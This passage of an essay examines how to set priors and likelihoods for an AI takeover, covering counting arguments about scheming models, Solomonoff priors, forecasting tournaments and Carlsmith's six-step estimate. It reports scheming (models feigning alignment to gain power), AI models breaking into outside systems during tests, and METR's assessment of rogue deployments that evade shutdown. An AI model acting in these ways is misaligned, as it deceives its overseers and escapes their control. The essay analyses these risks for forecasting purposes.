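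The rule also gives incoherent answers if a forecaster applies it separately to takeovers that begin in different places. Suppose she asks about takeovers that begin in the United States, in China, in Europe and anywhere else. None of the four has ever happened, so counting from 1956 gives each a probability of 26%, for a total of 104%. She can avoid this by applying the rule once, to takeovers of every kind, but she needs a reason to choose that category over a narrower or broader one.

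Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to repair Laplace's rule for a related question. He was estimating, for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 when counting from 1956, 7% when counting from 1800, and 43% when counting from 2000. The unit of time also affected the early predictions. The rule gives a 91% chance of success in the first ten years if each year is one attempt, but 99% if each month is.

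Davidson's main change was to drop the 50% chance in the first year, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. He replaced it with a probability that the forecaster chooses. If the chance in the first year is 1/N, and the forecaster learns from each failure at the speed that Davidson preferred, the formula becomes

m / (n + m + N − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. The table treats the formula as one for takeovers and applies it to the next 25 years.

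| Counting from | 1 in 2 in the first year (Laplace) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 83% | 20% | 8% | 2.4% |
| 1956 | 26% | 13% | 6% | 2.3% |
| 300,000 years ago | 0.008% | 0.008% | 0.008% | 0.008% |

With a more sensible first-year chance of 1 in N, the estimate hardly depends on whether we count from 1956 or 2022, but it depends heavily on N. Davidson chose N using reference classes. One was technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. Another was technology that transforms work and society. He settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central figure of 1 in 300, which gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Measuring effort by the number of researchers raised this to 8%, and measuring it by computing power raised it to 15%. His overall estimate was 8%, with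 a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He acknowledged that he weighted the methods by intuition and that his arguments from reference classes were fairly weak.

Davidson made the arbitrary choices visible and showed which of them mattered, but he still had to pick reference classes. That choice would be harder for a takeover, because no scientific field is trying to bring one about and the history of ambitious inventions is weak evidence of how often inventors lose control. If a takeover requires AGI, a prior for AGI can at most set an upper bound on the prior for a takeover. Davidson also deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were to AGI. A great deal of that evidence is available in 2026, so his 8% is now mainly of historical interest.

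### Equal shares for each possibility

Laplace used the principle of indifference when he treated every value of the sun's chance of rising as equally likely. Under this principle, people give each possibility the same probability unless they have a reason to favour one. It works well for dice, but for a takeover it is hard to decide what counts as one possibility. If the two possibilities are that a takeover happens by 2051 or that it doesn't, each gets 50%. The same reasoning gives 50% for a takeover by 2030, and both figures can be right only if there is no chance of a takeover between those dates.

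*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a geometry puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how they choose it. It is 1/3 if they join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if they pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if they pick a random point inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the line. All three methods treat the possibilities equally, and nobody can say which answer is correct without knowing how the line will be drawn.

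This matters for AI because a well-known argument for expecting AI systems to turn against people relies on counting. Developers adjust a model until its behaviour scores well, but they can't look up what goals it has acquired. It might behave well because it shares their goals, or it might have quite different goals and behave well only so that they will trust it and give it power. Researchers call the second case scheming. A model with almost any long-term goal could scheme, while only a narrow range of goals would make a model behave well without scheming. The argument concludes that there are many more possible schemers than honest models, so training will probably produce a schemer.

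Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, thinks much of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of this argument. He favours a version he calls "hazy". He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, and that this deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid them. He doesn't set his credence in proportion to the number of possible goals.

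*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) tests this reasoning on a question with a known answer. Researchers trained a neural network, the type of program behind modern AI, to add four-digit numbers by showing it 992 of the 100 million possible sums. An astronomical number of functions fit those 992 examples, and an average one would get about 1 in 20,000 of the remaining sums right. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would get almost all new sums wrong, but in practice networks do learn to add.

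Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These networks were usually very similar internally to good ones, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like a random draw, so the number of possible schemers is no evidence of how likely training is to produce one. They put the chance that scheming will arise on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less.

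Belrose and Pope's example refutes the strict version of the counting argument, but it can't support their 0.1% estimate. Refuting an argument for a high estimate only returns people to the estimate they had before they accepted it. To justify the low figure, Belrose and Pope need their other evidence, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, which counts against scheming because a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly once it could escape.

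Hubinger replied that they should have counted the internal settings that training adjusts, rather than the functions those settings produce, because many different settings can produce the same function. Imagine a network as a row of 1,000 switches. If a general method of adding takes up 400 of them, the other 600 can be in any position, so 2^600 settings contain that method. If a table of memorised answers takes up 900, only 2^100 settings contain the table. Settings with the method outnumber settings with the table by 2^500 to 1, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. Hubinger thinks this kind of counting can still support worries about schemers, though he accepts that nobody understands real networks well enough to do it.

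Carlsmith objected that people can't do without something like indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, most of us would put the probability that any particular resident is the murderer at about 1 in 1,000, even though nobody designed the town to work like a die. He is right about the town, because we know that murderers are people and that each resident is one person, so we know what to count. But nobody knows the right unit for counting the goals of an AI system.

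One commenter on the 2026 essay answered that the unit hardly matters, because goals friendly to humans would be rare on almost any way of dividing up the possibilities. In the commenter's made-up example, a random superintelligent network might have a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly, training on human writing might raise that to about 20%, and further training might raise it to about 50%. If training can raise the probability that far, the counting seems unimportant, because nearly everything depends on the training. The essay's author made a similar point about evolution. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but clever animals usually have legs because evolution favours legs.

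The experiments so far give some support to both sides. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. It had learned a wrong goal that fitted all its training. But when they moved the coin to random places in only a couple of per cent of the training levels, the problem went away. The experiment is a good reason to take wrong goals seriously, but it doesn't show how often they would appear in far more capable systems. A prior for scheming would also not be a prior for a takeover, since a schemer might fail.

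### Simple hypotheses

In the example with the switches, the method that needed fewer switches had more settings. In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff turned this preference for simplicity into a prior for any hypothesis. He represented each hypothesis as a computer program that prints the observations we would make if the hypothesis were true. A program L bits long, where a bit is a single 0 or 1, gets a weight of 2^−L, so every extra bit halves its weight. If several programs print the same observations, their weights add up.

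Suppose you have seen ten zeros in a row and want to predict the next digit. In a common programming language such as Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones, so Solomonoff's method favours another zero. But someone could design a language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is a single basic command, and then the method would favour a one. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls such languages "gruesome" and points out that the method gives no reason to prefer natural ones like Python.

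Solomonoff's defenders reply that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. Anyone can run programs from one language in another by adding a translator, so the shortest program for a hypothesis can't grow by more than the translator's length. That length is a constant, the same for every hypothesis. But *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that this constant "is not innocuous". Each bit halves the weight, so a constant of c bits can change a prior by a factor of 2^c. Ten bits make a factor of about 1,000, and a hundred bits, about a dozen letters in a text file, make a factor of about 10^30.

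Suppose the hypotheses involving an AI takeover have a combined prior of 10% in one programming language. In a second language, with a ready-made command for an AI system that deceives its makers, those hypotheses might be ten bits shorter relative to their rivals. Their odds would rise from 1:9 to 1,024:9, which puts the prior above 99%. In a third language, with a ready-made command for institutions that correct their mistakes, the takeover hypotheses might instead be ten bits longer relative to their rivals, and their prior would fall to about 0.01%. Evidence favoring a takeover with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would then only bring it back to about 10%.

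With enough data, the choice of language stops mattering. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that when there is little data, a person can choose a language that predicts anything. They recommend adding everything we already know, possibly all of science, to the data before making a prediction. This works well for most questions, but for a takeover it helps only if the likelihoods differ, meaning that what we already know is more probable under one side's hypotheses than under the other's.

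It would also help if everyone could agree on a natural language. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) considers allowing only languages with a short translator into some reference language, but finds that this just moves the problem to the choice of reference language. He also shows that the choice matters more for agents than for observers. Someone who uses a badly chosen language to predict a long sequence of digits will make a limited number of extra mistakes and then recover, but an agent that has to act on its predictions may never recover. Humanity is closer to the agent's position, because we could not recover from a mistake that led to a lasting takeover.

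Solomonoff's prior is also impossible to compute exactly. People can approximate it, but Neth shows that different approximations don't always converge as the data grow. So defenders who recommend approximations lose the guarantee that the choice of programming language will stop mattering with enough data.

Belrose and Pope make a simpler objection to arguments that schemers are likely because their goals can be simple. If we choose a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, our choice of language already sets the prior, and calling a hypothesis simple only repeats that it is likely.

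### Borrowed opinions

Most people who want a prior take one from experts instead of calculating it. This is sensible when the experts know something the rest of us don't. Hubinger, for example, can see how unreleased models behave. But if an expert had no count, theory or rule that worked, the borrowed figure has no such basis either.

An expert's figure is also a poor starting point for updating, because it already includes evidence. Hubinger, for instance, gave his after the break-in at Hugging Face. Suppose a reader adopts 10% as a prior for extinction, decides that the break-in has a likelihood ratio of 2, and moves to 18%. If Hubinger had already taken the break-in into account, the reader has counted it twice.

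Agreement between experts is good evidence only if they reached their views independently. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect many didn't. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Once a forecasting tournament publishes its median answer, later forecasters can start from that number and adjust it slightly. According to titotal, when a prominent thinker guesses 5% for some new risk, others cluster around the guess, and newcomers then treat 5% as the moderate position. If the thinker had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position.

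Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk compared these answers with a survey that asked 1,321 AI researchers the same question. The researchers' median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

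The answers of the 241 models are not independent evidence. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, further shaped by how developers trained the models to behave. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. That could mean that better models estimate the risk more accurately, or that they have absorbed more of the same literature. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still give the same answer.

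The format of a question can affect a person's answer more than anything they know. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 2%. When it gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to complete "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. These people may have had no fixed prior before being asked. Experts have thought about the question for longer, but they too have to choose a scale before they choose a number.

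### What a prior can still do

None of these methods produces a prior that someone who starts from a different one would have to accept, so a prior for a takeover is not grounded. It can still be coherent, and rules like Laplace's or Davidson's can be tested to a modest degree by applying them to past inventions and seeing how well they would have done.

These methods are better at ruling out estimates than at producing them. The 83% can be rejected because it depends on a 50% chance in the first year, which nobody believes, and the 0.008% because it depends on hundreds of thousands of years without computers. Low estimates are harder to rule out in general. As titotal points out, a guess at Tanzania's population can't be wrong by more than about five factors of ten, because the population is obviously between 10,000 and a billion. A small probability has no such lower limit, and not knowing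 about a subject is no reason to set one. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes says it would be overconfident to put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years below 5%, but the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

A forecaster who has looked at the reference classes, dropped the absurd starting points and allowed for the influence of other people's guesses might defend a prior of "a few per cent, give or take a factor of ten". That is still a judgement, and another careful forecaster could reject it in favour of 0.1%.

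## Where likelihoods could come from

A poor prior matters less when the evidence is strong, meaning that its likelihood ratio is far from 1. In 2026, several AI models broke into outside companies' systems during tests run by the models' developers. Suppose such break-ins are three times as likely if a takeover is coming as if it isn't. Someone who starts at 1% then moves to 2.9%, because odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 99. Someone who starts at 20% moves to 43%, because odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4.

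The result depends on the 3, and nobody has counted how often AI models break into companies in worlds that later suffer a takeover. A forecaster needs one prior but a new pair of likelihoods for every piece of evidence. The probability of the evidence if no takeover happens is especially hard to estimate.

### What "no takeover" covers

In the mammogram example, researchers could test women without cancer and count the false alarms. In the asteroid example, the same physics gives the probability of each telescope reading whether the asteroid will hit or miss. "No takeover" is much less specific than "no cancer" or "a miss". It covers futures in which AI research stalls, futures in which AI systems do as they are told, and futures in which they constantly misbehave but people always stop them. Break-ins are rare in some of these futures and routine in others.

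Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, agree on how likely break-ins would be by now in each kind of future. They put the chance at 5% if AI systems are basically obedient, 80% if the systems are unruly but people keep control, and 60% if a takeover is coming. The takeover estimate is lower than 80% because some takeovers would begin with systems that behaved well until it was too late.

Ana thinks that if there is no takeover, obedient systems are the likely reason, so she gives that future 80% of the "no takeover" probability and the unruly one 20%. She puts the chance of break-ins without a takeover at 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%, which makes the likelihood ratio 60/20, or 3. Ben reverses the weights and gets 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 80% = 65%, for a ratio of 0.92. The break-ins should make Ana much more worried and Ben very slightly less, although they agree on every fact and on all three likelihoods.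 They differ only in the weights, which are priors, so their likelihood of break-ins without a takeover can't be better grounded than those priors.

The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony, in *Scientific Inference* (1970), gave the name "catch-all hypothesis" to the possibility that none of the listed theories is true. Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), thought estimating its likelihood was hopeless, because it includes theories that nobody has invented, and saying what they predict would require foreseeing the future of science. He suggested comparing only the theories people already have, two at a time, so that the catch-all drops out of the calculation. This would let Ana and Ben agree that the break-ins favour "unruly but controlled" over "obedient" by 16 to 1, but it would never give them the probability of a takeover, because that requires a total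 over all the possibilities.

In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman considered how to assign probability to a newly invented theory. One option is to take some from the catch-all. He pointed out that if scientists keep doing this, later theories will start with so little probability that they hardly stand a chance, however good they are.

The economist Noah Smith seems to have met this problem in early 2026. He told Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, that he used to put human extinction at 0.1% and the collapse of civilisation at perhaps 1%, because he was thinking only about a godlike superintelligence, which he still considers unlikely to kill anyone. He now says roughly 10%. After seeing what AI agents could do, he realised that a very capable system might arrive before it had stable aims of its own, and that somebody could tell it to design and release a virus.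 That is misuse of AI rather than a takeover. Part of the change in his estimate came from evidence, but much of it came from a danger he hadn't considered before, and Bayes' theorem, as Chugg objected, has no rule for adding a new hypothesis.

Smith also argues that incidents of rogue AI lower the risk, because society responds to them after some initial difficulty. That puts him on Ben's side. Suppose two people start at 10%, and one gives an incident a likelihood ratio of 2 while the other gives it 1/2. The first rises to 18% and the second falls to 5%. After three independent incidents of the same strength, they are at 47% and 1.4%, even though both have followed the rules of probability.

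### Whether evidence brings people together

Bayesians often answer worries about priors by saying that enough evidence will make people agree, and theorems support this. In the book that set out his axioms, Savage proved that observers will almost certainly all become confident of the truth if they all give the true hypothesis some probability above zero, agree on the likelihoods, and see a long series of independent observations that the hypotheses predict differently.

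Coin flips show how quickly evidence can bring observers with very different priors close to agreement. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time. One observer starts with a 1% probability that it is biased, and another starts with 99%. Each head has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 in favour of bias, and each tail has a ratio of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. After 70 heads and 30 tails, the combined ratio is about 3,700, which raises the first observer's probability to 97% and the second's to above 99.99%.

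The believer's odds are still 9,801 times the doubter's, as they were at the start, because two people who use the same likelihood ratio multiply their odds by the same number. Their probabilities can come to agree only if both get close to 0% or both get close to 100%, and a few modest pieces of evidence won't move them that far.

The evidence on takeovers doesn't meet Savage's conditions because people disagree about the likelihoods and the observations are often not independent. Suppose four break-ins each have a likelihood ratio of 2. The combined ratio is 16 if they are independent, but not much above 2 if the same faulty test setup caused all of them.

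In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that observers who see the same evidence and agree about which events have zero probability will, with probability 1, end up with close forecasts of the future. This holds even if they disagree about likelihoods and the observations aren't independent. However, the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. Observers could disagree about whether a takeover will happen by 2051 until that year arrives, which is too late to help anyone deciding what to do in 2026.

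In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* (2021), Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed that people who disagree about which events have zero probability can move further apart as they see the same evidence, and stay apart forever, even though each of them updates correctly. This result is relevant to anyone who assigns zero probability to an AI system deceiving its makers. Most people in the debate would probably accept, if pressed, that the chance is above zero, so for them the problem is how fast shared evidence would bring their views together.

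### Rival theories and the same record

The LessWrong essayist who contrasted AI with a meteor sees a deeper obstacle to convergence. In one theory, AI systems deceive their makers until they can seize control, and in another, institutions keep them in check. The essayist argues that each year before any takeover fits both theories equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them stays close to 1. The essayist calls this evidential screening. The accompanying proof, which uses a version of Solomonoff's prior, shows that two observers whose frameworks make opposite theories simple can then disagree by almost the full gap between the high estimate and the low one.

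The two observers also read some evidence in opposite ways. If a new AI model finds a huge number of unknown flaws in software, one observer might see a system that can break into anything, and the other a tool for repairing everything. Suppose their odds differ by a factor of 1,000, and each new piece of evidence either halves or doubles that factor. If every piece halves it, they will agree after about 10 pieces. If 40% of the pieces double it, agreement takes about 50 pieces on average, and if 49% do, about 500. If half or more do, they have no reason to expect agreement.

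The commenter who raised the meteor objected more generally that strong evidence is common. They said that people who argue about AI doom also make claims about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, which others check against what they know. The commenter thought that an ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could resolve the dispute using only information available today, if necessary by simulating a million civilisations that build superintelligence. The essayist replied that unlimited computing power would let the reasoner calculate its prior perfectly but would not supply observations that favour one theory over the other.

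The reply is correct about what evidence has to do, but it assumes the point in dispute. The essayist defines screening and then makes it a condition of the main theorem, but nothing in the proof shows that the evidence about AI meets that condition. The essayist concedes that the theories predict some things with different accuracy, but argues that their supporters can adjust them until both fit the record. But suppose a man who trusts institutions said in 2023 that companies would never let their models break into outside systems. He can now say that institutions let a few break-ins happen and learn from them, but that is a new theory. It is narrower than "institutions will cope somehow" and deserves only part of the old prior. The failed prediction still counts against the version he started with.

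Small differences also add up. If every year's events favoured one theory by a ratio of only 1.2, and the years were independent, the combined ratio after 20 years would be 38, enough to take someone from 1% to 28%. Screening therefore requires the evidence not only to be weak but also to cancel out or stop arriving. That may well be true of AI, but it is a claim that people can investigate.

### What people should expect to believe later

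Bayes' theorem also limits how people can expect their own views to change. Your current probability must equal the average of the probabilities you might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely you are to reach each one. Bayesians call this the conservation of expected evidence. Suppose someone starts at 10% and shares Ana's likelihoods for break-ins, 60% if a takeover is coming and 20% if it isn't. Break-ins would move this person to 25%, and their absence would move them to 5.3%. They should expect break-ins with a probability of 24%, so the weighted average is 0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3%, which is 10%.

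Anyone who treats break-ins as evidence of higher risk must treat their absence as evidence of lower risk. Likewise, if Smith thinks that rogue AI incidents lower the risk, a long period without any should raise his estimate of it.

Carlsmith applied this to AI in an essay on predictable updating, written when GPT-4 was new. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Carlsmith suspects that many people in this position would say 10%, because a future machine doesn't frighten them as much as one they can talk to. They might guess that a scary GPT-6 would raise their estimate only to 20%, and so agree now that, if GPT-6 is scary, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if doom follows. If GPT-6 then does scare them, they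 will think the ticket is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30.

He thinks he made this mistake himself. In an earlier report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant advanced systems by then at 65%. By those figures, he should expect to feel about 92% sure that everyone would be fine once such systems existed. He expected to feel much less sure than that, so he concluded that 5% was too low.

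The rule also limits how likely you can think a large change of mind is. It allows at most a 50% chance that your probability will double, and at most a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. If someone at 1% thought there was a 20% chance of later reaching 10%, the average of their possible future probabilities would be at least 2%, when the rule requires it to be 1%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once gave a figure of one in five million. Someone with that figure can expect at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that takes them above 0.2%. People who are almost certain of doom must likewise be almost certain that nothing will ever give them much hope.

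You can still predict which way your view will probably move. In an example Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after a mile will tell you so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, and your chance of dying will then rise to 10%. In the other 20% of cases it will fall to zero, so the average is still 8%. Carlsmith thinks a sensible person could expect to grow more worried about AI in this way, as it becomes clear that very powerful systems are coming.

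The example works only if you can't hear from upstream whether the waterfall is big. This is the essayist's screening condition, and Carlsmith doubts that it holds completely for AI. He expects some clues to arrive in time but doesn't say how many. He also recalls someone worried about AI saying in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort, a combination the rule forbids.

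### Likelihoods from judgement

When there are no cases to count, experts can still judge the likelihoods. The CIA tried this around 1970, and Jack Zlotnick explained the method in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972). For each report, an analyst assumes each hypothesis in turn is true and judges how probable the report would be. Bayes' theorem then combines these judgements. The hope was that analysts would be better at these small judgements than at directly judging how probable a war is.

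Charles Fisk compared this method with ordinary estimates in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (1972), using the question of whether the Soviet Union would attack China after the border clashes of 1969, which it did not. In *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (1976), Nicholas Schweitzer reported that, in a later exercise on the chance of war in the Middle East, the method moved probabilities away from 50% faster and further than the analysts' own overall judgements did. This is an improvement if analysts are too cautious, but the result may be overconfident if several reports come from the same source and the calculation treats them as separate.

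Schweitzer also said that for a question to suit the method, its outcomes must be specific and exclude one another, relevant reports must keep coming in, and the event must be of a type that gives signs beforehand. A Soviet attack needed troops and supplies near the border, and analysts knew from earlier wars what such preparations looked like. An AI takeover easily meets the condition about reports, but the essayist and the commenter disagree about whether it would give signs beforehand.

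The Forecasting Research Institute has since tried to get similar judgements about AI. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI or its risks and three superforecasters. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, and which earlier events would change that probability most. They turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding them, and scored each by its value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. A question scores low if the event is almost certain not to happen or would barely change the person's estimate.

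Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions at about a minute each, and the researchers chose 13 for longer study. Eleven experts, all worried about AI, also answered some of these. On average, the superforecasters put extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 16.8%. The table shows how many times higher each group's probability would be after four of the events.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
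|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| By 2030, experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 0.8 | 1.5 |

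These figures are relative risks, which divide the new probability by the old one. A likelihood ratio divides the new odds by the old odds. The two are almost the same for small probabilities but differ more as probabilities grow. The experts' relative risk of 1.4 would raise their probability from 16.8% to about 23.5%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

In the last two rows, the same event would make one group more worried and the other less. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a reason for the last row. The superforecasters may have assumed that a world without aligned AI in 2070 would probably have no very capable AI, while the experts presumably pictured capable systems that nobody had managed to align. So the event covered several different futures, and the two groups weighted them differently, as Ana and Ben did with "no takeover".

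The numbers also depend heavily on a few people's answers. Only four to six experts answered each question. One superforecaster produced most of the 13.4 by saying the event would raise the chance of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. Of the other seven superforecasters, three wouldn't have changed their estimate, and one would have lowered it.

Seven of the superforecasters later gave probabilities for every combination of four events. These were the first three in the table and a disaster in which AI systems kill more than a million people and the world responds badly. Their estimate would be 10.7 times higher if all four happened and would fall to 0.3 times its current value if none did. Multiplying the four separate figures would have given a rise of about 1,400 times, which is impossible from a starting point of 0.25%. Some of the difference comes from extreme answers that inflate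 the averages. The rest arises because events like these overlap, so a forecaster who treats them as independent can be badly wrong.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a separate project the institute ran in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, forecast, and argued online and in video calls about whether AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years, that would begin before 2100. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worrier 31.

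The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worriers' median fell from 25% to 20%, but not mainly because the sceptics had persuaded them. Three of the six worriers who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

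Such stubbornness also appears in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents on other questions said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that they hadn't, and 41% said that it was complicated.

The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap between the camps. This is the closest thing to a test of the screening argument, and it gives the argument some support, because after weeks of searching, people on both sides found few events before 2030 that would help distinguish their theories. But the 5% is an average over the possible answers to a single question, and the researchers didn't ask how much several surprising answers together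 would narrow the gap.

For each camp, the most informative question was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether superforecasters would raise their estimates, and the worriers' was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve theirs. If those researchers did so, the median worrier's estimate would drop from 25% to 6% and the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%, bringing the camps closer. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to the worriers' question would, on average, widen the disagreement, measured on a logarithmic scale that gives weight to changes among small probabilities.

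### Agreeing on the evidence beforehand

The essayist proposes that rival camps choose precursors, observable events that both expect to come before a catastrophe, and agree on what each event would mean before anyone knows whether it will happen. The suggested example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. Besides agreeing that the event is necessary for a takeover, both sides have to agree that seeing it should raise the probability of a takeover and that not seeing it should lower it.

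One question in the adversarial collaboration came close to this. It asked whether, by the end of 2030, the testing organisation METR or a similar group would conclude that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Nearly everyone agreed that a "yes" would be bad news. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration would shift their views. The worriers expected such abilities so strongly that several years without them would be a relief.

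Agreement about the direction still left the size of the update open. The researchers illustrated the typical disagreement with a sceptic, Blake, who started at 0.2%, and a worrier, Yael, who started at 22.9%. A "yes" would take Blake to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, moving them further apart. The implied likelihood ratios are about 1.1 and 1.5. A "no" would take Yael down to 19.4% and barely move Blake, and it accounts for all of the expected narrowing between them.

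For Blake and Yael to reach a grounded probability, they would have to agree on the size of the ratios too, and the evidence would have to be far stronger. With shared ratios, bringing both of them below 1% would take evidence of about 30 to 1 against a catastrophe, and bringing both above 90% would take about 4,500 to 1 in favour. Several independent precursors could together provide evidence that strong, if Blake and Yael settled the ratios beforehand and stuck to them.

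The METR question is already partly answered. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the leading companies in early 2026 plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so the answer could be "yes" well before 2030.

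## Multiplying the steps of a scenario

Forecasters who have no past takeovers to count often start from a story about how one would happen. They split the story into steps, give each step a probability, and multiply. Each probability has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened. For a story with three steps A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The formula is always true, but people get wrong answers if they ignore its conditions. Suppose a river runs through two towns, and each floods in one year out of ten. Multiplying 10% by 10% gives a 1% chance that both flood in the same year. But if a flood in the upstream town reaches the downstream town 80% of the time, the chance is 10% × 80%, or 8%.

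### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known calculation of this type for AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he estimated how likely AI systems were to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power would help those plans succeed.

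Other people have since estimated probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, collected estimates from superforecasters, which Carlsmith published in October 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares his estimates with the superforecasters' medians and the estimates of two reviewers, Thorstad and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

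| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 75% |
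| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% | 90% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 44% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 65% |

Carlsmith told readers not to put much weight on his numbers. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Low values for every step gave a product of about 1%, and high values gave about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. His most recent public figure is from November 2025, when he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire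 future of the human species. This figure has no deadline and covers more than the six steps, so it can't be compared directly with the 5%.

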